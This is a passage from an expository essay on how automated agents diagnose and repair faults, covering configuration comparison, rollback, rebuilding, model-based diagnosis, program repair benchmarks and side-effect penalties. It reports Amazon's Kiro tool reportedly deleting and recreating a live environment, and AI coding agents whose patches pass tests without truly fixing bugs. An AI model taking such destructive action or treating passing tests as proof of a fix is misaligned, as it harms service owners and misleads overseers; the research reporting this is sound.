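Before the count, each suspect setting has a probability of 1/105, or just under 0.01. If all the other machines share one value for a setting and the faulty machine has a different one, that probability rises more than thirtyfold. If the setting differs on almost every machine, as the last website visited does, an unusual value only about doubles it. The formula therefore needs no separate noise filter for much of the ordinary variation among machines.

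The scores are good for ranking suspects but aren't exact probabilities. If the other 104 suspects all had the common value, the scores would add up to about 0.8, although the assumption of exactly one cause requires a total of 1. The tool calculates each score separately and doesn't correct the total.

The researchers tested PeerPressure on 20 real problems whose causes they already knew, chosen from 129 because they were easy to reproduce. The suspect sets ranged from 8 to 26,308 entries, with a reported median of 1,171. The researchers report that the cause ranked first without ties in 12 cases, but their table shows 11. In another case, a missing browser menu, the cause tied for first with two other entries.

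For the remaining cases, the paper reports that the tool reduced the candidates by three orders of magnitude. The table shows a reduction that large for only two of the seven cases that have a rank. In the other five, the cause ranked between second and 16th, and the tool reduced the candidates by a factor of roughly 110 to 610. This is still useful, because an engineer can try 16 settings but not 1,779. The results also depended on the machine. The cause of a slow instant messenger ranked first on one PC and 12th on two others.

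A larger sample usually helped, but not always. The cause of the missing menu had an average rank of 6.4 with five samples and tied for first with two other entries with 50. But the cause of a missing option to resize pictures fell from an average rank of 8.4 with five samples to 16th with all 87. When the fault lay in a setting with 65 possible values, the cause ranked ninth, because the formula rates a setting with that much variety as less likely to be at fault.

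Statistics also can't separate changes that always occur together. Suppose only one of the shop's twenty servers has received Thursday's release, and the agent compares it with the other nineteen. All four changes are unique to the faulty server, so each has c = 2, m = 0 and a score of (19 + 2)/(19 + 8) = 0.78. The equal scores don't help the agent choose among the four changes, whereas delta debugging separates them in three tests.

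### How the assumptions fail

These methods assume, to different degrees, that there is one fault, that settings act independently, that the peers are healthy and that the cause is in the difference set. Mill recognised the first two problems in his own methods, admitting in a later chapter that he had so far supposed, for simplicity, that each effect has a single cause and doesn't mix with other effects.

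Suppose the shop has two faults. The limit is 50, and the new library makes every lookup wait for a server that no longer exists. PeerPressure changes one suspect at a time. It restores the limit, the timeouts continue, and it sets the limit back to 50. Then it restores the old library, the timeouts continue, and it puts the new one back. It has now undone two correct repairs, so a setting may be one of the faults even if restoring it doesn't help. Delta debugging would find one of the faults, and Zeller advises undoing that one and running the search again.

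Two settings can also cause a fault only in combination. Suppose the new limit is 100 connections instead of 500, and the new library holds each connection for 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2, which raises the number the service needs from 80 to 160. Either change alone is harmless, because 80 connections fit within the new limit and 160 fit within the old one. With both changes, the service fails because it needs 160 connections and has 100. Now suppose nine of the nineteen healthy servers have the new limit with the old library, and the other ten have the new library with the old limit. Both of the faulty server's values are then common among healthy servers. If there are four suspect settings, each starts with a score of 0.25, and PeerPressure lowers the limit's score to about 0.20 and the library's to about 0.18.

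Delta debugging finds this pair in three tests, because the program fails with both changes but passes with either one alone. Undoing either change would end the timeouts, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer one. To see that it should restore the limit and not the library, the agent has to know that the library contains a security update. It also has to consider that restoring only one of two parts that changed together can itself do harm.

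The peers may have the same fault. This happened in PeerPressure's nineteenth case, where one user installed a browser toolbar and it then appeared for everyone on the PC. The paper gives no rank for this case, but the only two machines with the toolbar both had the faulty value, so N = 2, c = 2 and m = 2 in the formula. With an illustrative 105 suspects, the score is 4/628, or about 0.006. The entry's score before the comparison was 0.0095, so the comparison makes the real cause seem less likely to be at fault. The other 85 machines don't have the toolbar, so they provide no value to compare.

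A few sick peers can also lower the cause's score in a large sample. When the option to resize pictures was missing, five of the 87 machines had the same fault, and the cause scored about 0.003. Without those five, c would presumably have been 2 and m would have been 0, for a score of about 0.024.

Finally, the cause may not be in the difference set. The user may have chosen a "good" date on which the fault was already present, which Wang, Verbowski and colleagues attribute to poor memory or to the delay between the damage and the first symptom. Or nobody may have recorded the cause. If the shop is failing because traffic has risen to 3,000 requests a second, the record of settings still contains four differences. A tool that ranks possible causes will put one of them first, but restoring all four won't help.

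An agent can guard against this by testing the reference before it searches. Zeller's method requires that yesterday's version pass the test, and Chronus requires different results at the two ends of its range. If Monday's version also times out under today's traffic, none of the four changes is needed to explain the failure. Strider and PeerPressure don't require anyone to run the reference, which makes them quicker to use but more likely to point to the wrong cause.

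The check requires a reference that can be run. Zeller (2002), in *Why does my program fail?*, points out that measurements and experiments are both expensive in classical diagnosis, so engineers rely on models. They also need a model or a specification when no working case exists.

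## Restoring one difference, rolling back or rebuilding

Suppose the shop's agent has run Monday's version under Thursday's traffic, seen it pass, and traced the timeouts to the limit of 50. It can set that one value back to 500, return the whole release to Monday's version, or delete the servers and rebuild them from Monday's definition. All three repairs use the same reference, but they differ in how much they change besides the limit.

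### Convergent maintenance

Mark Burgess, a physicist who wrote the administration tool Cfengine in the 1990s, argues for changing as little as possible. In *Testable System Administration* he objects to what he calls demolition, which is wiping a faulty machine and reinstalling everything. Many organisations do this because they have no easy way to find out what changed. He compares it to tearing down a building to change a lightbulb. His alternative, convergent maintenance, starts from a written policy that gives the desired state of each part of the machine. A program keeps checking the machine against the policy and corrects whatever differs.

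His example is a web server whose long configuration file includes a list of modules. The administrator wants to add support for the PHP language and remove a module with a security hole, so they state that the list must contain the PHP module and must not contain the insecure one. Cfengine edits only the list instead of replacing the whole file, so the administrator doesn't need to know what else is in the file or who manages it.

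The corrections have to be idempotent, meaning that making one twice has the same result as making it once. "Set the limit to 500" and "raise the limit by 450" would both repair the shop's service the first time, but only the first is idempotent. If a script accidentally ran the second one again, the limit would be 950.

Setting a value is idempotent, but it can't be reversed without a record of the earlier value. *On system rollback and totalised fields* (Burgess and Couch, 2021) expresses this in algebra. Let C(q) be the operation that sets a value X to q, and Δ(d) the operation that adds d to it. Applying C(q) twice still gives q, while applying Δ(d) twice gives X + 2d. But Δ(d) has an inverse, Δ(−d), and C(q) has none, because every starting value leads to the same result. In the paper's notation, C(q) multiplies X by zero and then adds q, so reversing it would mean dividing by zero.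 An agent that has raised the limit from 50 to 500 by adding 450 can subtract 450 again. If it set the limit to 500 directly, it can't work out the old value from the result, so it needs a checkpoint to restore it. Burgess and Couch call the belief in a generic undo button for any software a "persistent myth".

Convergent maintenance also needs the parts of the machine to be independent. If each operation affects only its own setting, the agent can run them in any order and reach the same state. Burgess admits that "no actual systems are built using these pure constructions". Software packages, for example, bundle many files and settings together and hide the details from the administrator. He doesn't know whether convergent operations alone could manage a whole operating system, though he says the approximation has worked well on millions of computers.

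Burgess and Couch (2006), in *Modeling Next Generation Configuration Management Tools*, describe these ties between settings using aspects. An aspect is a group of settings together with the constraints that their values must jointly satisfy. For instance, a computer's name may appear in many files that all have to agree, so an agent that restores the old name in only one file creates a new fault. In the shop, the library and the returns route form an aspect because the route works only with the new library. The only combination ruled out is the old library with the route, so an agent that restores the old library must also remove the route.

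Administrators often don't know about such constraints or have forgotten them. The agent can't be sure from the list alone that the connection limit is independent of the other three changes, even though it looks that way.

### Replaying changes in the tested order

Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, think this uncertainty is a reason to manage machines differently. They distinguish three conditions:

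- **Divergence:** the machines drift away from any description of how they should be.
- **Convergence:** a tool moves the machines towards a description that covers only part of what is on their disks.
- **Congruence:** everything on the disks that administrators manage matches a complete description.

They suggest testing whether a company has reached congruence by asking how it would rebuild its oldest and most complicated machine. It probably has if a tool could repeat years of administrators' work in an hour, unattended, with only users' data coming from backups. Such a tool keeps a journal of every change since the first installation and makes the same changes in the same order on every machine of that kind.

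Their argument for keeping the order goes as follows:

1. An administration tool runs on the machine it is changing, so one change can affect how the tool carries out the next.
2. The same changes in a different order may therefore produce a different machine. If two packages each bring their own copy of a shared file, the machine keeps the copy from whichever came last.
3. Nobody can test every order. Eight changes have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, which would take 4.6 years at an hour each.
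4. Administrators have already tested one order, the one in which they first made the changes. Repeating it is the cheapest way to get a machine that they know works.

Upgrading Cfengine illustrates the first step. Version 2 supports instructions that version 1 does not. If a machine receives a file of version 2 instructions before it has version 2, version 1 fails on the file, and the machine may lose the program that would have corrected the mistake.

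The argument also limits what an agent can safely undo. Suppose a machine received change A and then change B. Removing B's files may not return the machine to its state after A, because B may have overwritten parts of A, and users' data may now be in a form that only B can read. Traugott and Brown consider a rollback safe only if it restores a complete earlier copy. They also advise against editing the journal once its changes are in use, and recommend adding a correction at the end instead.

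For the shop, that would mean a fifth entry, "set the limit to 500", which the engineers try on a test machine and then apply everywhere. The result is the same as with convergent maintenance. The two approaches differ when a machine has drifted and nobody knows why. Burgess's tool would correct the settings in its policy and continue running, whereas Traugott and Brown would treat the machine as if an intruder had broken into it, correct the cause and rebuild.

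Burgess's best reply is that a recipe depends on its starting point. If something has changed the machine without being recorded in the journal, the next step may not work as it did in the test. In his slides *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*, Burgess calls ordered control fragile for this reason, although he grants that some tasks depend on order.

Traugott and Brown answer that nobody can prove in advance that two changes are independent. Inspection and testing can find interference but can't show that none remains, and a wrong guess may stop a whole company's work. A tool that checks a few hundred files also leaves the others unchecked, and any of those may affect a later change. But they concede that a convergent tool detects and repairs drift by itself, and is much better than letting machines diverge. They also say they haven't proved the link between order and reliability. Their evidence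 is their own experience and a calculated cost curve for a company with 300 machines. Burgess and Traugott each wrote a tool that uses the approach he recommends.

Researchers can check how often changes that look independent interfere with each other. Hanappi, Hummer and Dustdar (2016), in *Asserting Reliable Convergence for Configuration Management Scripts*, did so for scripts for Puppet, a later tool of the same family as Cfengine. They check pairs of resources, the items that a script manages, for a property called preservation. If it holds for every pair, the whole configuration converges, so they don't have to try every order. Eight resources can be ordered in 40,320 ways but make only 28 pairs. Their tool found all the known problems of this kind in one set of scripts and some previously undiscovered bugs in a large random sample. The bugs support Traugott and Brown's warning that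 administrators misjudge independence. But the method weakens the third step of Traugott and Brown's argument, because an agent may be able to rule out interference without testing every order.

### Several minimal repairs

An agent told to change as little as possible may still have several repairs to choose from. In *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases*, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki use a precise definition of such repairs from their 1999 work. They treat a database r as a set of facts that must obey certain rules, its integrity constraints IC. A repair of r is a database r′ that satisfies IC and for which r Δ r′, the set of facts found in only one of the two databases, is minimal. Minimal here means that no other database satisfying IC differs from r by only part of that set.

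In their example, the rule is that each person has one salary, but a table gives V. Smith two, 5,000 and 8,000. P. Jones earns 3,000. Deleting either of Smith's entries gives a repair, but deleting both does not, because it removes more than the rule requires. If 20 people each had two salaries, there would be 2²⁰ repairs, more than a million. Arenas and colleagues therefore look for what is true in every repair, such as that Jones earns 3,000 and that Smith earns more than 4,000.

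These repairs stay close to the broken database, and written rules determine what counts as repaired. They are not anchored in the sense used here because they don't rely on a state that was observed to work. A known-good reference can still help the agent choose between them. If last month's payroll lists 5,000 for Smith and nobody has approved a rise, the agent has a reason to delete the 8,000 entry.

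The agent could also choose the repair with the fewest changes, which Lopatenko and Bertossi (2016) treat as a separate kind of repair in *Complexity of Consistent Query Answering in Databases*. Every such repair is minimal in the first sense, but a repair can be minimal in that sense without having the fewest changes. One example is the variant of the shop's fault in which the new limit is 100 and the new library holds each connection for twice as long. The rules are that requests must not time out and that the returns route, if present, must work.

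| Changes undone | Timeouts | Returns route | Minimal repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | stop | works | yes |
| Library | stop | fails | no, breaks a rule |
| Returns route | continue | gone | no, breaks a rule |
| Library and returns route | stop | gone | yes |
| Limit and log path | stop | works | no, the limit is enough |

Both minimal repairs keep the new log path, so the agent can decide to leave it alone before choosing between them. Restoring the limit takes one change and the other repair takes two, so counting changes favours restoring the limit. (Applying the database definition to settings is an inference.) But counting gives a security update the same weight as a log path. If Thursday's release had not included the returns route, undoing the library update would also take one change, and the two repairs would tie even though undoing the update reopens a security hole.

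An agent can also narrow the choice by restricting the kind of change. *A logic-based framework for database repairs* (2023) includes repairs that only delete facts and repairs that only add them. Suppose one of the shop's orders refers to a customer missing from the customer table. The agent can delete the order or add the customer. Both repairs change one fact, but deleting the order loses the record of a sale, so minimal change alone does not protect the data.

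### Rewind, repair and replay

Suppose Thursday's release had also saved some orders with the wrong delivery address. Restoring Monday's database would remove the wrong addresses, along with every good order since Monday.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an e-mail store that can go back without losing later work. (This is Aaron Brown. Traugott's co-author is Lance Brown.) Their method has three steps:

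1. **Rewind:** return everything on the disks, including the operating system and users' data, to a time before the damage.
2. **Repair:** make whatever changes will prevent the fault.
3. **Replay:** carry out users' later requests again on the repaired system.

A program between the users and the mail server makes the third step, replaying, possible. Before the server handles a request, the program records what the user wanted, such as "delete this message", rather than which parts of the disk changed. The operator can then replay the requests even after replacing the server's software. Copying the later data back would be simpler but would also bring back the damage. Ordinary backups let an operator rewind and repair but not replay, while database recovery logs allow rewinding and replaying but no repair in between.

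In a test with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took nearly ten minutes. Replay ran at 1.3 times the rate at which requests had arrived, so half an hour of peak traffic took about 23 minutes to replay. At that rate, three days of constant peak traffic would take 2.3 days, which makes an old snapshot much less useful than a recent one. A 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of requests. Brown and Patterson did not measure whether operators repair real faults better with this tool.

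Replay can contradict what users have already seen. If the repair adds a spam filter, a message that somebody read yesterday may disappear, and the system puts a note in the mailbox to explain. If a user read and deleted a message whose text differs on replay, the system can cancel the deletion and tell the user, because they might have kept the new version.

Rejected mail needs more care. The system normally waits four hours before telling the sender that delivery has permanently failed. If the operator corrects a wrong setting within that time, replay can deliver the message. After the notice goes out, replay must not deliver the message, because the sender may already have acted on the notice.

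### Effects outside the system

The mail system can rewind its disks, but not what a sender has read. An agent that handles returns in the shop faces the same limit. Suppose it has to record that an item has arrived, refund the customer and send a confirmation, and it crashes after the refund. It may now have three different jobs:

- **Restoring internal state** returns the shop's own records to an earlier version.
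- **Compensating a half-finished task** means taking new actions to bring it to an acceptable end. The agent could send the missing confirmation or, if the return was invalid, ask for the money back.
- **Undoing an outside effect** requires somebody else's cooperation, and may be impossible. The bank might reverse the refund, but nobody can make the customer forget an e-mail.

Doing only the first can make things worse. If the agent restores the records from before the refund, the shop loses its record of the payment, but the customer still has the money. If the agent then restarts the task, it will pay twice. Ding and colleagues treat commitments to the outside world separately from an agent's memory, and say that they must remain traceable to the records that authorised them. One way to ensure this is to keep the list of payments somewhere that a rollback does not touch. The 435 works in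 the survey focus more on how agents store and retrieve information than on how they recover from bad records, and the survey calls rollback the rarest capability.

### The Kiro report

The largest of these repairs is deleting an environment and creating it again, which Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, reportedly chose to do in December 2025. The *Financial Times* based its story on four people familiar with the matter, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

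Amazon blames user error and calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to running systems. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second such event affected its cloud business. In its public statement, Amazon disputes the cause and scale of the December interruption but does not address whether Kiro deleted anything. Both accounts could be partly right, because the tool may have chosen a drastic action that correct permissions would have stopped.

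Neither account identifies what Kiro would have used to recreate the environment. If it had used a definition that worked the week before, the rebuild would have been anchored. But it would not have been conservative, because a conservative repair changes little beyond the fault and leaves a way back. Deleting the old environment first takes the service down until the new one is ready, and destroys any data or settings missing from the definition. If the rebuild then fails, the agent can't return even to the faulty version unless it has saved a checkpoint elsewhere.

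The shop's options show that the two properties are separate.

| Repair | Anchored? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the limit of 500 from Monday | yes | nothing |
| Calculate from the traffic that 500 is enough | no | nothing |
| Roll back the release | yes | library, log path and returns route |
| Delete the servers and rebuild Monday's version | yes | all of these, plus anything missing from the definition, and the service is down meanwhile |

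A rebuild can still be the right choice. Burgess and Couch's 2021 paper gives the example of an administrator who removes a firewall, lets in a virus, and then puts the firewall back. The setting is restored, but the machine is still infected. If the shop's engineers suspected an intruder, they could not trust a list of four differences, and a rebuild would remove changes nobody had found. They could make the rebuild safer by building the new servers beside the old ones, testing them under real traffic, and deleting the old ones only after customers had moved.

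## Repair from a model or specification

Restoring a setting, rolling back and rebuilding all depend on a state that worked. An agent without one can start from the design, which describes the parts, how they connect and what each should do. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) showed how to find the faulty parts using only that description and the observed behaviour.

### Diagnosis from first principles

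Reiter defines a system as a pair (SD, COMPONENTS), where COMPONENTS is a finite set of parts. SD, the system description, is a set of logical sentences about how the parts connect and what each does when it works normally. In these sentences, AB(c) means that component c is abnormal. For example, if x is an AND gate and AB(x) is false, then x outputs 1 exactly when both its inputs are 1. This rule does not specify what an abnormal gate does. OBS is the set of observations.

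There is something to diagnose when SD and OBS contradict the assumption that every component is normal. A diagnosis is a set Δ of components for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∉ Δ}

is consistent, and which has no proper subset with the same property. In other words, the contradiction disappears if exactly these components are faulty, and it comes back if the agent suspects only some of them.

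Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits and outputs a sum digit and a carry. Its exclusive-or gates output 1 when their two inputs differ, its AND gates when both inputs are 1, and its OR gate when at least one input is 1. Suppose the three digits are 1, 0 and 1.

| Gate | Kind | Inputs | Normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | exclusive-or | first and second digits | 1 |
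| X2 | exclusive-or | X1's output and third digit | 0 (the sum digit) |
| A1 | AND | first and second digits | 0 |
| A2 | AND | X1's output and third digit | 1 |
| O1 | OR | outputs of A1 and A2 | 1 (the carry) |

The digits add up to two, which is 10 in binary, so the circuit should give a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1. It gives a sum digit of 1 and a carry of 0, so both are wrong.

The agent now looks for conflict sets, which are sets of components that cannot all be normal given the observations. There are two minimal ones:

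- **{X1, X2}.** If X1 is normal, it outputs 1. X2 then receives 1 and 1, and if it is normal too, it outputs 0. But the observed sum digit is 1.
- **{X1, A2, O1}.** If X1 is normal, A2 receives 1 and 1. If A2 is normal, it outputs 1, and a normal O1 then outputs 1 whatever A1 does. But the observed carry is 0.

Every conflict set contains at least one faulty component. A hitting set is any set that includes at least one member of each conflict set, and Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets. In this example, the diagnoses are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}.

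A single fault in X1 explains both wrong digits. If X1 outputs 0, X2 receives 0 and 1 and outputs 1, while A2 and O1 both output 0. The other diagnoses require two faults, which is less likely if gates fail independently. The agent can check by measuring X1's output. If it is 0, X1 is faulty. If it is 1, X2 is faulty along with either A2 or O1, and the agent can tell which by measuring A2's output.

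With five gates there are 2⁵ = 32 sets to try, and the number doubles with every gate. Reiter's algorithm avoids trying them all:

1. Ask a theorem prover for a conflict set. Suppose it returns {X1, X2}.
2. Set X1 aside and ask again. The other four gates can all be normal, so {X1} is a diagnosis.
3. Set X2 aside instead. A conflict remains, {X1, A2, O1}.
4. Set X2 aside together with each of these in turn. Skip X2 with X1, because X1 alone was enough. X2 with A2 and X2 with O1 both leave no conflict, so both pairs are diagnoses.

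This takes five calls to the prover. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* that Reiter's published algorithm can miss diagnoses under certain conditions, and gave a revised version with a proof. Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu later extended this kind of diagnosis to printers, refineries and manufacturing lines.

The shop's failure has the same structure. If an agent knows only that 400 requests arrive every second and many time out, the cause could be a slow database or a low connection limit. Timing one lookup rules out a slow database, because the lookup takes a fifth of a second, as it should. The agent that built a retry-and-cache layer had skipped this measurement.

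### What comparison cannot do

Reiter's method works even if the adder left the factory with its fault, because it doesn't depend on whether the circuit ever gave the right answer. Calculating the shop's connection limit from its traffic likewise works even if the limit was never right.

A model also helps when every peer has the same fault, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the other servers are set. For example, every machine with the same version of a program has the same security holes, and all of them look healthy until somebody exploits one. An older version may have the same holes, since nobody knew to look for them.

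Finally, a state that worked may no longer be good enough. If traffic outgrows Monday's limit, the agent can calculate a higher one. Nobody has run the service with the new limit, so the agent has to check that the database can handle the extra connections.

These advantages depend on the model being right. An agent with an outdated circuit diagram will suspect working gates. Even after a correct diagnosis, the agent may still have to work out the repair. An engineer who knows that X1 is broken can replace it with another exclusive-or gate, but a programmer who knows which function is wrong still has to write a correct one.

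### Repairing programs against tests

Few programs have a complete logical description, but many have tests. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe tools that generate many candidate patches and keep one that passes. The tests that already pass stand for behaviour to preserve, and the failing ones point to the bug. GenProg, one of the best-known early tools, works roughly like this:

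1. Find the statements that run during failing tests.
2. Change some of them at random, by deleting statements or copying others from elsewhere in the same program.
3. Run the tests on each changed program and score it by how many it passes.
4. Select programs at random, favouring high scores, then combine and change them again. Stop when one passes every test or time runs out.

AI coding agents reason about the code instead of changing it at random, but they too often stop when the tests pass. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct if it does what people need in every situation the program will encounter. A plausible patch that isn't correct has overfitted the tests.

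Smith and colleagues measured overfitting in 2015, before language models wrote patches. They collected 998 faulty versions of six C programs from a beginners' course. The instructor's solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long. For each program, the instructor wrote one set of tests from the assignment, and a tool generated most of a second set to exercise every branch of the instructor's solution. The researchers gave GenProg and a second repair tool, TrpAutoRepair, all or some of the instructor's tests and kept the other set to judge the patches.

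GenProg found a patch for 466 of 778 faulty student programs and TrpAutoRepair for 444. The median patch from each tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests, and the means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. A program had at most ten tests of each kind, so 75% can mean two failures out of eight. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix it. More thorough tests gave better patches. The students' own repairs also overfitted, and the tools did no worse.

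### Wrong patches from current agents

Today's agents repair far larger programs. Most measurements use SWE-bench or a benchmark modelled on it. The agent receives a real project's code and a problem report, and its patch must then pass hidden tests from the developers' own fix. In one task from the Django web framework, agents had to change how a program passes a database password to another program. The password must be text when it is passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 patches that left out the conversion to text but still passed, because the original test used only a password that was already text.

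Several teams have applied a stricter check to patches that had already passed one set of tests. Yu and colleagues wrote extra tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for scripts that behave the same under the original program and the developers' fix but differently under the patch. *SWE-Gate* (2026) tests whether a patch respects code-review constraints that the agents were given in advance. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) runs the developers' tests on patches that passed tests written by an AI tool.

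| Measurement | Patches that passed at first | Failed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 leading agents | 19.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854, from a small model | 26.1% |
| *SWE-Gate* | 644, from four models | 34.3% |
| *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* | 229, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.8% |

These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Zhang and colleagues could not determine whether another 37.3% of their patches were correct, and their method misses fixes that are merely incomplete. But when two of the researchers checked 15 patches the method had marked as wrong, one agreed about 10 and the other about 12. The patches also come from small or older models, and the best models of late 2026 may do better.

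Human reviewers are stricter still. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions (they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had adopted). Some objections were about style, so the figure doesn't measure how many patches were wrong.

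An agent often has no tests for the problem and writes its own. If it has misunderstood the problem, its patch and its test can share the mistake. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports that for one agent, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a test of the agent's own choosing produced a patch that failed the benchmark's tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well agents' tests distinguish good patches from bad. Wu and colleagues report that the best set-up produced tests that failed on the broken program and passed on the developers' fix in 59% of tasks, but only 9% of tasks had tests that also accepted every correct patch in a large sample and rejected every wrong one.

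Revising a patch until it passes such tests brings only a modest gain. Wu and colleagues report that, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revision raised the number of patches that passed the generated tests from 229 to 251, but the number of those that failed the hidden tests also rose, from 50 to 64. The number that passed both therefore rose by only eight.

One common mistake is to repair the place where the failure appears. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler should pack long lists of arguments into an array, but sometimes did not because a constant was wrong. The part that runs the program then read an ordinary value as an array and crashed. The developers corrected the constant, while an AI agent added a check at the point of the crash. The check stopped that crash, but the compiler still produced bad instructions.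 A similar call elsewhere would still crash, and in some cases the program would continue with the wrong arguments without warning.

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 security holes. The top three stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. Their success rates fell to between 75% and 82% when the repairs were tested on more crashing inputs, and to about half when the program also had to behave like a correctly repaired copy on ordinary inputs. The researchers chose holes whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so agents probably do better on a typical hole.

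An engineer writing for CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, saw the same pattern when he gave nine Kubernetes bugs to Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the correct fix passed an error to the calling function and changed that function to tolerate it. Every version of the agent suppressed the error at its source instead. In another bug, one version corrected a faulty sorting routine but missed a second routine with the same fault. Nine bugs are too few to estimate a rate, and he graded the patches against human fixes that were still under review.

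All this is good evidence that passing tests is a weak reason to trust a new patch, but it is weaker evidence for anchored repair, because none of these measurements compares the two kinds of repair on the same faults. Rolling the shop back to Monday would also pass a test for timeouts while reopening a security hole. Many of the benchmark tasks, like the change to Django's password handling, require something the program has never done, so the agents had no earlier version with that behavior to restore.

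### Another program as the reference

A repair tool can also infer the intended behaviour from a second program that does the same job. It analyses this reference implementation symbolically, working out a formula for the result instead of running the program on one input at a time. It derives a specification from the formula, then searches for a patch that makes the broken program meet that specification.

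Suppose the shop charges for delivery on orders under $50, but its new checkout program mistakenly sets the threshold at $60. The tests cover orders of $20, $55 and $80, and only the $55 order fails. A tool that has only the tests could move the threshold to $55, which would pass all three tests but still charge a customer who spends $52 for delivery. The old checkout program gives free delivery exactly when the total is at least $50, so its results differ from the new program's for every total from $50 up to $60. The patch has to set the threshold at $50 to remove all of these differences.

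The two programs may be in different languages and share no lines, so a text comparison would show that everything differs. The set of differences is small only when their behaviour is compared. The tool can use the reference to decide what behaviour is correct, but it still has to write the code that produces it.

The reference may be wrong, or may behave in ways that the repaired program doesn't need to copy. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, a tool compared patches with the developers' fixed versions on generated inputs and found differences in 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had judged correct. Ten of those patches were wrong, but the other six were false alarms, partly because the developers' versions were imperfect. In another study, 260 of 877 passing patches behaved differently from the reference. The researchers examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong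 and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. An agent should therefore treat a difference from the reference as a reason to investigate. Shen and colleagues checked every developer's fix by hand before using it as a standard, and discarded those that had not removed the cause of the security hole.

### Is a specification a reference?

Reiter's agent compares a circuit with its description, much as the shop's agent compares Thursday's state with Monday's. A design document containing "limit: 500" declares a desired state, so an agent can compare the live setting with it and copy the value. A specification can therefore be a reference, and repairing a system to match it is an anchored repair.

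But "requests do not time out" is a specification too, and it contains no setting to copy. It lets an agent judge a repair without supplying one. The contrast between the two kinds of repair therefore involves two separate properties of the standard: whether anyone has seen it work, and whether it contains the change that the agent needs. (This division is an inference from the cases above.)

| Standard for the shop's repair | Has anyone seen it work? | Does it contain the new value? |
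|---|---|---|
| A test for timeouts | no | no |
| A design document that gives the limit | not necessarily | yes |
| A similar service with a different design | yes | no |
| Monday's state | yes | yes |

Monday's state has both properties, and an agent with only a test for timeouts has neither. The remaining difference between a past working state and a specification is mostly one of evidence. A state that worked proves that its requirements can all be met together, at least under that day's conditions, whereas a specification may contain requirements that no system can meet at once. A working state also satisfies requirements that nobody thought to write down, though it includes accidental features that nobody needs.

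Written standards are often wrong in practice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, by engineers and AI agents. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, others accept incomplete fixes, and some task descriptions point to the wrong behaviour. Zhang and colleagues concluded that 55% of the 2,001 training tasks they judged had a test that a correct fix could fail. On one such task, their model failed all eight attempts, then succeeded in seven of eight after they added a sentence stating the missing requirement.

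Repair from scratch sometimes reuses existing code or fixes. GenProg copies statements from elsewhere in the program because a programmer who got something wrong in one place has probably got it right in another. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, a quarter of agents' patches on an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fixes, and they suspect that the models had memorised them. A remembered fix is a kind of worked exemplar, but it lacks the date, version or conditions that would show whether it still applies.

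An agent can also write a new repair and use the old state to check it. The shop's agent could replay Monday's lookups through both Monday's version and the new retry-and-cache layer, with the same data behind each, and compare the answers. This would reveal a cache that returns outdated prices, but it would miss the limit of 50 unless the agent also emptied the cache and sent Monday's full traffic.

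## Baselines in measures of an agent's impact

AI safety researchers penalise an agent for departing from a baseline because an agent rewarded only for its task has no incentive to preserve anything else. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its path rather than go around it. Nobody can list in advance everything the robot must leave alone, so the penalty has to cover changes in general.

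Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total at each step t:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

- sₜ is the state at step t, and aₜ is the action the agent takes in it.
- r is the reward for the task.
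- s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline, the state with which the result of the action is compared.
- d is the deviation, a measure of how far the actual state is from the baseline.
- β is the weight of the penalty.

The penalty is weighed against the task's reward, so the agent can still make changes that the task needs. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which a flat ban on irreversible changes would forbid. A weighted penalty allows it when the reward for the omelette is large enough. The agent still walks around the vase, because breaking it would save too little time to be worth the penalty.

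### Three baselines

Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the state s₀ in which the agent began.
- **Inaction since the start:** the state that would exist at step t if the agent had never done anything.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the state that would exist at step t if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, with all its earlier actions unchanged.

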